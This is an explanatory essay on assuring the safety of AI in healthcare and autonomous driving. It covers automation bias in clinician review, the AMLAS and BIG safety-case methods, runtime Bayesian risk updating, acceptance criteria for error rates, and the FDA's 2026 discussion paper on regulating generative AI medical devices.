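Hospitals often plan for a clinician to catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases. A reviewer corrects 80% of its wrong answers but also changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones. The combined error rate is

5% × 0.2 + 95% × 0.02 = 2.9%

If the reviewer comes to trust the AI and corrects only 40% of its wrong answers, the rate rises to 4.9%, and the review takes a clinician's time with almost no benefit.

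Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in aviation, monitoring tasks and medical diagnosis, and notes that the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured how much wrong AI suggestions can mislead radiologists. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

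| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The suggestions were simulated, and a real product that made so many errors would probably lose its users' trust. But a product that is usually right could plausibly make users less watchful.

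Physicians trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases. Physicians who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

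*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment that surveyed 259 clinicians in nine US states about treatment decisions. Inaccurate AI predictions made their decisions significantly less accurate than when they worked alone. Withholding those predictions restored part of the accuracy, but clinicians then more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. This increase appeared only among clinicians without experience of AI. Some clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. If so, developers need to test the message clinicians see when a prediction is withheld as carefully as they test the rule for withholding it.

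Better warnings can help reviewers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit could be smaller in practice, because when an error is the model's own rather than planted, the three raters may share it and show a green light.

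Physicians don't necessarily over-rely on AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The physicians' notes didn't differ detectably from those written without the chatbot, which suggests that they weren't simply copying its assessments. However, the trial didn't measure what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong, which is when their review matters most.

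A human reviewer who misunderstands the machine can also confidently override a correct indication. Bloomfield and Rushby recount the Kegworth air crash of January 1989, in which the left engine of a Boeing 737 was damaged and smoke entered the cabin. In the earlier models the pilots knew, smoke would have indicated a problem with the right engine, so they shut that one down, although several instruments correctly indicated the left. The left engine later failed, and 47 people died.

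### The case for assuring the system without its AI

Winther and Fredriksen argue that developers put too much effort into making AI itself safe. Proving that a large neural network is safe isn't practical, and restricting the network enough to make a proof possible may remove the reason for using it. If conventional parts keep the system safe, the AI can be as complex as its developers like and can keep learning in service. They point out that people usually want AI for reasons other than safety, such as efficiency or smoother driving.

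The argument is strong for a chemical tank or a drone in a fenced block of airspace, where a conventional sensor measures the quantity that matters. It is much weaker where the hazard is hard to recognise. If a classifier misses a tumour on an X-ray, no simple rule can find the error, so the hospital must rely on another classifier or a radiologist, both of which also make errors. UpDoc involves both situations. Conventional logic can limit the dose, but it can't determine whether the patient said "sixty" or "one sixty".

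Driving is also hard to fit into the argument. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a car could stay in its lane by following a cable in the road, and avoid collisions by using laser or radar sensors with simple rules. A cable would work on a bus route, but a car would need one under every road it uses. Winther and Fredriksen acknowledge that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, and give autonomous driving as an example.

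Even with an independent guard, the safety claim needs a limit on how often the AI creates situations in which the guard has to act. Suppose the guard fails in one in 10,000 of these situations, and the AI creates one every 100 hours. The system then fails dangerously about once in a million hours. If an update makes the AI create such a situation every hour, the system fails 100 times as often, even though the guard has not changed. Winther and Fredriksen propose letting the old controller take over before the guard has to act. The guard then has to act less often, but engineers need evidence about the monitor that decides when to switch.

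A guard can also reduce performance. If it rejects every action that a conventional rule can't justify, it will reject some that are better than the conventional ones. A car that must always leave 55 metres can't use a safe 40-metre gap, even if its AI has correctly judged that the car ahead has poor brakes.

Bloomfield and Rushby would give only modest credit to a guard that itself needs AI to perceive the road, and would back it up with a conventional emergency system. They propose several such systems for different situations, such as radar with hard braking for dense traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control for motorways, with a detector to choose between them. The detector would need its own assurance, and they say only that it could conceivably work without AI.

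## From component errors to a safety case for the whole system

A guard or a human reviewer changes how many of an AI's errors reach a patient or a pedestrian. To judge the whole system, engineers have to convert the AI's error rate into a rate of harm, then argue that this rate is acceptable.

### From an error rate to a rate of harm

Suppose a triage tool handles 200,000 patients a year, 10,000 of whom are emergencies. It misses 3% of the emergencies, and staff catch 80% of those misses. The number that nobody catches is

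10,000 × 0.03 × (1 − 0.8) = 60

If staff catch only half of the misses, uncaught emergencies rise to 150, although the tool hasn't changed. A more accurate tool can even lead to more harm. If an update cuts the misses from 3% to 2%, but staff come to trust the tool and catch half of them instead of 80%, uncaught emergencies rise from 60 to 100. The experiments on over-reliance make such a change in staff behaviour plausible.

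The 80% must be the share of the tool's real misses that staff catch. Staff might catch 80% of the errors that researchers plant in a trial but fewer of the real ones, because a heart attack without chest pain can mislead both the software and the nurse. Sixty uncaught emergencies are 0.6% of emergencies but only 0.03% of patients, so a manufacturer can make the tool look 20 times safer by reporting the rate per patient. Not every uncaught emergency causes harm. If the delay kills or permanently injures one in ten of these patients, 60 uncaught emergencies lead to six deaths or permanent injuries a year.

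For a car, the main complication is that it sees the same pedestrian in many frames, so the error rate per frame doesn't determine how often it fails to brake. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 5% of frames, and the car brakes if it detects a pedestrian in any of ten frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a pedestrian in all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. But if the detector misses the same 5% of pedestrians in every frame, the car fails to brake for one pedestrian in 20.

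A small group of hard cases is enough to invalidate the calculation. Suppose the detector never detects 1% of pedestrians, perhaps because of their clothing, and misses the rest independently in about 4% of frames. Its error rate per frame is still 5%, but it misses one pedestrian in 100 completely. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because a pedestrian's clothing and the lighting hardly change in a tenth of a second.

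*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) sets a requirement to limit such runs of misses. SMIRK is an automatic emergency brake for a simulated car that takes ten images a second. Its detector may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres more than once in at most 1% of five-image sequences. In internal tests, this happened in 0.24% of sequences, which meets the requirement, although the results compare the figure with a limit of 3% instead of 1%.

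The same tests show that the misses were clustered. The detector missed the pedestrian in 173 of about 101,500 images, or 0.17%. If misses were independent at that rate, only about 0.003% of the sequences would contain two or more, and the measured figure is dozens of times higher. All 173 misses occurred within 50 metres, where the car has the least room to brake.

### The claims and evidence in a safety case

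*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's method for building a safety case for a learned component. The top claim is that, in a defined environment, the component satisfies the safety requirements the wider system places on it. Six stages of work supply the argument and evidence. Borg and colleagues applied all six to SMIRK, and believe theirs was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its developers.

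| Stage | Claim | Evidence for SMIRK | Where statistics enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component's requirements cover its part in the system's hazards | Analysis of two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for no reason | The share of the system's risk that the component may cause |
| Safety requirements | Measurable targets capture those requirements | Formal inspection of targets, such as 93% accuracy within 80 metres | The thresholds |
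| Data management | The images are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Checks on the distances, positions and types of pedestrian | How well the sample represents actual use |
| Model learning | Developers trained and selected a suitable model | Results on internal test images | Error rates for comparing models |
| Verification | The model meets its targets on images that did not influence its training | A separate test set with children, who were absent from the internal test images | Upper bounds on failure rates |
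| Deployment | The component is safe within the whole system | 38 driving scenarios, repeated with random changes of up to 10% | The system's failure rate, and whether test conditions match those in use |

The bounds from testing therefore support only some of the claims, and most of the others depend on judgement. For example, AMLAS illustrates how engineers might turn "identify pedestrians in their correct position" into a rule that the box around a pedestrian may be no more than 10% too large. Engineers need expert review and simulation to judge whether a detector that follows this rule will keep pedestrians safe. An accuracy target also treats errors alike even when their consequences differ. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less dangerous than misreading it as 70.

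A model's measured error rate depends partly on how the data was labelled. AMLAS cites a study by Krause and colleagues in which three eye specialists labelled retinal images. When the specialists settled disagreements by discussion instead of majority vote, the same model's measured errors fell by 30%.

SMIRK also shows why the safety argument has to cover more than the model. The pedestrian detector alone raised false alarms in 0.42% of images, above the limit of 0.1%. Borg and colleagues added an anomaly detector that rejects images unlike the training data, which reduced the rate to 0.012%. False alarms matter because a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system misses but has no chance to counteract sudden braking.

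The deployment tests provide much less statistical evidence. Borg and colleagues chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of distance, speed, angle and other conditions, so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. This is an efficient way to find faults, but even 25 passes out of 25 would rule out only failure rates above about 11%, and only if the scenarios were a random sample of driving, which they were not. SMIRK's operational design domain is also limited to rural roads on clear days, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

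AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk for the whole system as given, so that level needs a separate justification. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) places the AMLAS claims inside a larger structure, which it calls balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG). The top level is an ethical argument that the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. The argument below it is that the system stays safe both inside and outside its defined operating context. The AMLAS argument about the model supports this second argument.

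For the triage tool, the ethical argument would have to cover who the 60 uncaught patients are. If 40 of them came from a minority group that makes up a tenth of emergencies, the total would be the same but the risk would be very unevenly distributed. The system argument would cover the staff's 80%, and the AMLAS argument the tool's 3%.

Habli and colleagues illustrate the link between hazard and model with software that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can harm the patient. The original model recommended sudden changes in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made them in 3% of the same cases. The developers altered one of the model's inputs and trained it with a penalty for large dose changes, which reduced the figure to 8%. A measure of general accuracy might never have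 revealed this problem. The improved model still recommended sudden changes almost three times as often as clinicians made them, and the comparison doesn't show whether patients would have fared better.

### A 2026 proposal for systems that keep changing

AMLAS mainly addresses models that developers train on labelled examples before deployment. A hospital that builds a triage tool on a hosted language model can't inspect the training data, and the supplier may change the model. The BIG Argument has a separate branch for general-purpose models, supported by evaluations, independent audits and attempts to provoke harmful outputs. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that research on such arguments is at an early stage.

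Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Besides the loss of repeatability and the unannounced updates, they note that developers of generative AI discover many of its capabilities only after training and often have no agreed right answer to test against.

Lee and colleagues propose a catalogue of types of claim, argument and evidence that developers can combine, rather than a fixed sequence of stages. It also includes reusable patterns for recurring problems such as model updates. If nobody can establish the right answer for every case, the developer can use a comparative argument, which claims that the AI is no worse than the existing process. Lee and colleagues warn that the existing process may itself never have been certified, and that comparative arguments rely more on statistical inference than on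 deduction.

For the triage tool, AMLAS gives more precise guidance on what to do and in what order, while the catalogue gives a hospital more options when it can't obtain the evidence that AMLAS requires. However, a developer could use this flexibility to choose the types of argument that are easiest to satisfy. Lee and colleagues apply their approach to an AI that evaluates bids for government contracts, so its usefulness for medicine and transport remains untested.

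There is also little evidence that safety cases in general make systems safer. Habli and colleagues admit that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, and cite the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, which drew attention to the danger of a safety case becoming a paper exercise.

### Updating the risk during operation

A safety case written before release uses average conditions, but the risk changes with the weather, the road and the input. In 2025, two groups proposed using a Bayesian network to update the safety case during operation. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, each with a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that influence it. When a sensor detects fog, for example, the network recalculates the probabilities of everything that depends on fog.

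Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, combined such a network with SafeML, a method that checks whether an input resembles the training data. Their example is a platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a human-driven one. A classifier reads the speed-limit signs. The process has four steps:

1. The classifier reads a sign, say as 60 km/h.
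2. SafeML compares the image's colour values with those of training images of 60 km/h signs. It measures how far the values would have to move for the two distributions to match.
3. SafeML estimates how often a random sample would differ by at least as much. If the answer is 1% or less for any of the three colour channels, it flags the reading as unreliable. (This is the published formula. One sentence in the text says that all three channels must differ.)
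4. The network combines the flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors, and gives a probability for each of six safety states.

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 40 km/h past a 30 km/h sign that the classifier has read as 60. The vehicle is speeding but appears to be within the limit. The table shows the network's output with and without a flag, with some of the six states combined.

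| State | No flag | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Fully safe | 42% | 2% |
| Safe with uncertainty, or warning | 25% | 9% |
| Elevated or high risk | 28% | 34% |
| Critical AI failure | 4% | 54% |

The flag changes the most probable state from "fully safe" to "critical AI failure", and the vehicle switches to a simpler form of cruise control. This shows that the network responds to a warning as its designers intended. Arshadizadeh and colleagues tested only ten cases this way, in simulation, and did not measure accidents. In two of the ten, SafeML flagged a sign that the classifier had read correctly. They consider such false alarms harmless, but a platoon that often dropped into its fallback mode would lose much of its purpose. They also report that SafeML sometimes misses a bad reading.

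Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, start from the hazard instead. Their example is a self-parking car that might hit a pedestrian hidden behind another object. They draw a fault tree, which breaks an accident down into the events that could cause it, alone or in combination. They then convert the tree into a Bayesian network and add three influences: how well the training data cover the relevant situations, how uncertain the detector is, and how thoroughly engineers have tested it.

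Suppose a collision requires a pedestrian to step out and the detector to miss her. If a pedestrian steps out in one manoeuvre in 1,000, and the detector misses 2% of pedestrians in clear air and 20% in fog, fog raises the risk from 2 to 20 in 100,000 manoeuvres. If fog also makes pedestrians more likely to step out, multiplying the average rates of the two events would give the wrong risk. Engineers can account for this by including fog in the network.

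Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran the network in the CARLA driving simulator while a script changed the weather. The network produced a confidence value as the car drove, but they did not test whether the detector misses more pedestrians when this value is low, so it is unknown whether a low value is a useful warning. Experts supply the initial probabilities, though data can later refine them. The measure of data coverage is crude. It is the number of relevant scenes divided by the size of the dataset, so 1,000 foggy images of one street score as well as 1,000 foggy images of different streets.

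They also used simulation data to learn the limits within which the car may operate. Two of the published rules conflict. Under the same light, fog and sun conditions, one excludes all speeds above about 44 km/h, while the other allows speeds above about 57 km/h if the rain is light enough. An automatic update like this needs its own check before anyone adds it to a safety case.

### Choosing the acceptance criterion

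All these methods compare a risk with a threshold, and the result can depend more on the threshold than on the AI. The table applies three invented criteria to the triage tool.

| Criterion | Uncaught emergencies allowed per 10,000 | Staff catch 80% (60 uncaught) | Staff catch half (150 uncaught) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An absolute rate of 1 in 1,000 | 10 | Fails | Fails |
| The average nurse, who misses 2% | 200 | Passes | Passes |
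| A careful and competent nurse, who misses 1% | 100 | Passes | Fails |

An absolute rate is clear and doesn't fall when human performance is poor, but someone has to justify the number. SMIRK's 93% accuracy target comes from an illustrative example in AMLAS. Borg and colleagues checked that the target was workable for SMIRK, but that doesn't show society should accept it.

Comparing a machine with the average human shows whether replacing people with it would reduce harm. But that average includes drunk and exhausted people, so a machine can beat it and still do worse than most people on a normal day. A machine can also have a low overall error rate while making errors that hardly any person would make. For example, a car with a low crash rate might still drive into a parked fire engine in broad daylight.

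A careful and competent human driver is a stricter standard and closer to how people judge one another after an accident. It is also harder to measure, because crash statistics don't record which drivers were being careful. Researchers would have to define such a driver and estimate their death rate. Demonstrating a lower death rate also takes more driving. If careful drivers had half the average rate, a car would need about 550 million miles without a death to match them, compared with 275 million to match the average.

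Engineers can combine criteria for different errors. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite that detects wildfires. It must identify 95% of the active fires in its images, which is an absolute criterion, and raise no more false alarms than the existing alert service, which averages 52 a month.

Statistics can't determine which criterion is right. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, separate the value judgement in setting a threshold from the factual claim that a system meets it. In their example, engineers can measure whether a lift's cables are 100 times stronger than the load requires, but whether they ought to be 1,000 times stronger is a value judgement. A manufacturer that sets the threshold after seeing the test results mixes the two, and can make almost any system pass.

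### The argument that doctors and drivers vary too

Human variation is a good argument against making exact repeatability a condition of safety for AI. Two doctors may give the same patient different advice, and one driver may brake later on Friday than on Monday, so it is arguably inconsistent to reject a machine because its outputs vary. But this doesn't show that a particular machine's error rate is acceptable, and there are at least three reasons to treat a machine's variation differently from a person's.

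One difference between human professionals and machines is accountability. A hospital can question a doctor who makes a dangerous error, and a regulator can stop her from practising. Hawkins and colleagues add that society may let an accountable professional interpret a vague safety standard. A driver, for example, can decide on the spot what a safe gap is, but developers who hand that decision to a machine have to set the threshold during design. The law could make the manufacturer answer for the result, so the difference is a reason to assign responsibility clearly and state the threshold openly, not evidence that the machine is more dangerous.

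Another reason is that people can explain their decisions. A colleague can ask a doctor why she wants to discharge a patient and may discover that she overlooked a blood result. However, people's explanations are sometimes wrong, and a language model can also produce a fluent explanation. An explanation is useful here if it helps someone find the error in time, and developers can test whether it does.

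The third reason is that a shared error changes how the risk is distributed. Suppose 1,000 clinics each have a doctor with a 1% chance of adopting a dangerous habit in a given year, independently of the others. About ten clinics will be affected each year, and very rarely more than 25. Now suppose all the clinics use the same AI, and each year there is a 1% chance that an update introduces the same dangerous error in all of them. The average is still ten clinics a year, but all 1,000 are affected in about one year in 100 and none in the other years.

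A shared error also makes second opinions less useful. A patient who goes to another clinic may find a doctor who doesn't make the same mistake, but a repeatable model will give the same wrong answer at every clinic that uses it. But the manufacturer can correct a shared error everywhere with one update, while retraining 1,000 doctors takes years. Whether a fleet is safer than a group of varied people therefore depends partly on how quickly someone notices the error and corrects it.

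### The objection that the numbers are falsely precise

A safety case may combine a measured error rate with an expert's guess and report the result to several decimal places. Critics can reasonably object that this precision is false. In the platoon example, the network's output for an unflagged vehicle is "fully safe", even though the three most dangerous states have a combined probability of 32%. If 32% were a real frequency, nobody should let the vehicle keep driving. The figures are better understood as scores that rank the states.

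Kaas and Habli's account of safety claims supports part of the objection. They regard a safety claim as fallible knowledge, which means people can have good reasons to believe it and still be wrong, whatever percentages the safety case gives.

Leaving out the numbers would not remove the guesses. A hospital that says only that its staff "provide effective oversight" is still assuming a catch rate, but nobody can check it. It is better to give ranges, separate measurements from judgements, and see whether the decision changes within the range. With the flag, the two most severe states in the platoon example have a combined probability of 76%, and both require the fallback mode, so a fairly large error in either figure would not change the decision.

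The decision about the triage tool is less secure. Suppose a test on about 4,500 emergencies puts the miss rate between 2.5% and 3.5%, and experts believe that staff catch between 50% and 80% of the misses. Between 50 and 175 of every 10,000 emergencies would then go uncaught, so the hospital can't claim to meet the limit of 100 for a careful and competent nurse. Measuring the miss rate exactly, at 3%, would only narrow the range to between 60 and 150. If the hospital instead found that staff catch 80% of the misses, the range would be 50 to 70, and the tool would pass. The hospital should therefore measure how often staff catch misses before it spends more on testing the software.

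## How medical regulators treat variable and fallible AI

Medical regulators allow a diagnostic device to be wrong some of the time, but they expect the manufacturer to measure how often and compare the result with an acceptance criterion. This practice suits a frozen classifier but is harder to apply to generative AI, which produces text or images that can vary from run to run. In October 2026 the FDA was still collecting advice on how to regulate generative AI.

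### A device authorised with a known error rate

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in a year, without a doctor checking the photographs first.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report the trial behind that decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and 819 had complete results. To judge the device's accuracy, they compared its results with diagnoses that a specialist reading centre made from separate, more detailed images. The trial had preset goals for sensitivity (the share of people with the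 disease whom the device detects) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the device clears).

| | Goal | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Both results exceeded the goals, but the interval for sensitivity starts below 85%, so the true sensitivity could be below the goal.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. At the measured rates, the device misses about 13 of those 100 and refers about 84 people who don't have the disease. About 1.5% of the people it clears have the disease. Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on the alternative, since a clinic that can't offer eye examinations misses all 100.

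An operator never takes exactly the same photograph twice, so the FDA's regulation for this type of device requires clinical data on how the output varies with the user and the camera. It also forbids manufacturers from treating several samples from one patient as independent without good reason, because doing so would overstate the evidence, as with the repeated runs described earlier.

Two competing products for the same disease, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, reached the American market in 2020 and 2022. But few AI devices have come with a trial like this one. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, most of which used the 510(k) route, where a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Coleman (2026), in a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, cites research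 that found many devices lacked robust clinical evaluations, and a 2025 study that found AI devices without validation were more likely to be recalled. This doesn't prove that the missing validation led to the recalls, because a careless manufacturer may both skip validation and make a worse product.

### What the FDA says changes with generative AI

The FDA wrote *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) for a November meeting of its digital health advisory committee. In this summary, the agency describes older AI models as "generally considered reproducible", even if nobody can fully explain them, but notes that manufacturers may intend generative products to give "variable outputs for the same inputs". Such products may also depend on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company develops and changes often.

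The FDA's first concern is that variable output makes a device's intended use unclear, and intended use determines how the agency regulates it. One of its examples is an app that lists reported interactions between a herb and a drug. The FDA considers a conventional version low-risk and doesn't intend to enforce its requirements. A generative version might usually do the same job but sometimes invent an interaction or direct the patient to a different treatment. Similarly, software that summarises a consultation could add a diagnosis that the doctor never mentioned. IDx-DR has only a few possible outputs, so it can't do this, and its trial could count the errors in each.

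In its questions for the same meeting, the FDA (2024) wrote that monitoring after release may be important for generative devices "particularly because they are non-deterministic". According to the FDA's record of the committee's advice, the members wanted manufacturers to describe a device's repeatability, reproducibility, error rates, hallucination rates and the severity of its errors before authorisation. They acknowledged this may be difficult when the device uses another company's foundation model.

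### Whether any authorised device uses generative AI

Accounts conflict on whether the FDA has authorised any device enabled by generative AI. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive in 2026 that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none enabled by generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), however, cites UpDoc, the insulin software cleared in December 2025, as proof that a narrow function based on a language model can be cleared. Elsewhere, Innolitics describes the role of UpDoc's voice AI as limited.

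The disagreement may be about definitions. In its 2024 summary, the FDA counts a device as generative if generative methods are "integral to the device's output or functionality". UpDoc calculates doses by conventional logic, so the FDA may not regard the conversation as integral. But a patient who reports glucose readings by voice depends on the conversation for a correct dose, so it could also count as integral. The FDA has not publicly explained how it classified UpDoc.

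Some generative products have reached patients without authorisation. In a pilot called TEMPO, the FDA exempts companies from authorisation while they collect real-world data. According to MedTech Dive, one participant is Limbic, which provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

Other products have only a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up development and review but does not permit sale. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two that received it in 2026. Both draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review.

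### The 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The paper also leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to do what it discusses. Rick Abramson, who directs the agency's digital health centre, has said that the goal is formal guidance, but that may take a while. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance only years later.

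The paper outlines a way to rate risk on two axes. One is how independently the software acts, from giving general information, through directing the user towards an action and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. The FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them, include the following:

| | Lower consequences | Higher consequences |
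|---|---|---|
| **Software gives information** | Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advising whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| **Software acts alone** | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower a product's position on the first axis. A product for patients may rank higher on the second axis because patients are less able to check the output. The FDA would also count errors in both directions, so a chatbot that sends everyone to the emergency department would not automatically be considered safe.

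Neither axis measures how often the software is wrong or how much its answers vary. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes to the usual method for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Less oversight makes an error more likely to cause harm, but testing is still needed to find the error rate. The FDA suggests scaling the amount of evidence to a product's position on the axes but, as Covington notes, doesn't specify what evidence each position would require.

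### Testing a device like a doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to generative AI devices, similar to the way doctors are assessed. The agency argues that doctors aren't tested on every case they might meet. Medical schools and licensing bodies examine a sample of their knowledge, then supervise them at work. Under the FDA's approach, the manufacturer would first run a large set of non-clinical tests, called benchmarking, on the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, not on the foundation model alone.

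Innolitics lists ten areas that the tests could cover, including recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use and calculating doses. One area, robustness and reproducibility, includes repeated runs, paraphrases, reordered input and long conversations. Another is calibration, where false confidence would count as a safety failure.

Suppose a manufacturer writes 50 clinical scenarios, words each in five ways and runs every wording 20 times. If all 5,000 outputs are safe, that is good evidence that the device is safe in those 50 scenarios. But if the scenarios are a random sample of those that will arise in use, up to about 6% of all scenarios could still produce dangerous answers. Only testing more scenarios would lower this figure.

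Another weakness of published benchmarks is that their questions may have been in the model's training data. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) cites an experiment in which subtle changes to a programming benchmark lowered the scores of 51 models by 39.4% on average. Paraphrasing the questions can expose both this overfitting and unstable answers.

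Someone also has to mark thousands of free-text answers. The FDA's principles allow the marker to be another language model, provided it is independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the model being tested. Separate ownership may not be enough, because models from different companies often share errors. Innolitics recommends having people mark a subsample of the answers to check the marker's accuracy.

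If a question has no single right answer, the device's output could be compared with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. The choice of comparator can determine whether the device passes, as it did for the triage tool. Lenz objects, more basically, that the paper doesn't discuss how manufacturers should specify requirements for devices with varied outputs. Without such requirements, there is no basis for setting an acceptance criterion such as IDx-DR's 85%.

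After benchmarking would come clinical confirmation, for which the FDA describes five approaches in order of increasing rigour:

1. The manufacturer runs the device on stored data from real patients.
2. The device runs alongside normal care, but nobody uses its outputs (shadow deployment).
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
4. Clinicians judge its outputs on real cases.
5. Researchers follow patients in a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

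A low-risk device might not need a prospective study. The first two approaches put no patient at risk and make it easy to run each case several times. But they can't measure whether a clinician would catch a wrong answer, because no clinician acts on the output.

### Accepting more uncertainty before release

The FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" if the manufacturer monitors the device more closely after release. It mentions three forms of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and looking for drift in performance.

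Innolitics strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before release covers one version of the model and one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also argues that the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics is paid to help manufacturers through FDA review and has campaigned for the exchange since 2024, but its argument about versions is sound.

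Monitoring finds errors only after they have reached patients. Suppose 1,000 patients a week use a device, and clinicians review a random 5% of its answers. On average, the device will have given 20 dangerous answers by the time the reviewers see one. This average is the same whatever the error rate, but reaching it takes about a week at an error rate of 2% and about 20 weeks at 0.1%. If the reviewers recognise only 80% of the dangerous answers they see, the average rises to 25. That might be tolerable for advice on poison ivy, but not for software that starts stroke treatment.

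Lenz doubts that the FDA will go through with it. The agency has suggested that data collected after release could fill gaps in the evidence about effectiveness, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept such data. She adds that the monitoring may require new legal powers.

### Opposing comments on the proposal

The public could comment until 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a society of regulatory professionals, puts the number of comments at more than 500.

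The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device manufacturers, developers of foundation models and healthcare systems, supports using the two axes to guide risk management and evidence, but opposes using them to decide a device's legal class. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples because two manufacturers could place similar products differently. It also asks for requirements that rise gradually, so that manufacturers do not design products to stay just below a boundary.

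The Chamber objects to treating products for patients as riskier by default. In its view, the risk depends on whether anyone qualified checks the output before it affects treatment. This is compatible with much of the FDA's reasoning. A doctor will see a list of questions for a patient's next appointment, but may not see an instruction to change tonight's insulin dose before the patient follows it.

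It also rejects general "competency" and calls for tests of the specific tasks a device is meant to perform. The evidence on rewording supports this objection. Examiners can test a doctor on a sample of questions because a doctor who correctly answers a question about kidney function can usually still answer it when it is reworded. Language models often can't, so a pass on a sample is weaker evidence of how they will do on other questions.

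Healthcare providers are mainly concerned about responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to answer for safety and performance, because the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. This is reasonable for the software's own error rate, but the harm also depends on how many errors staff catch, which a developer can't measure without the hospital's help. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, which in her experience doesn't always happen, and that hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly.
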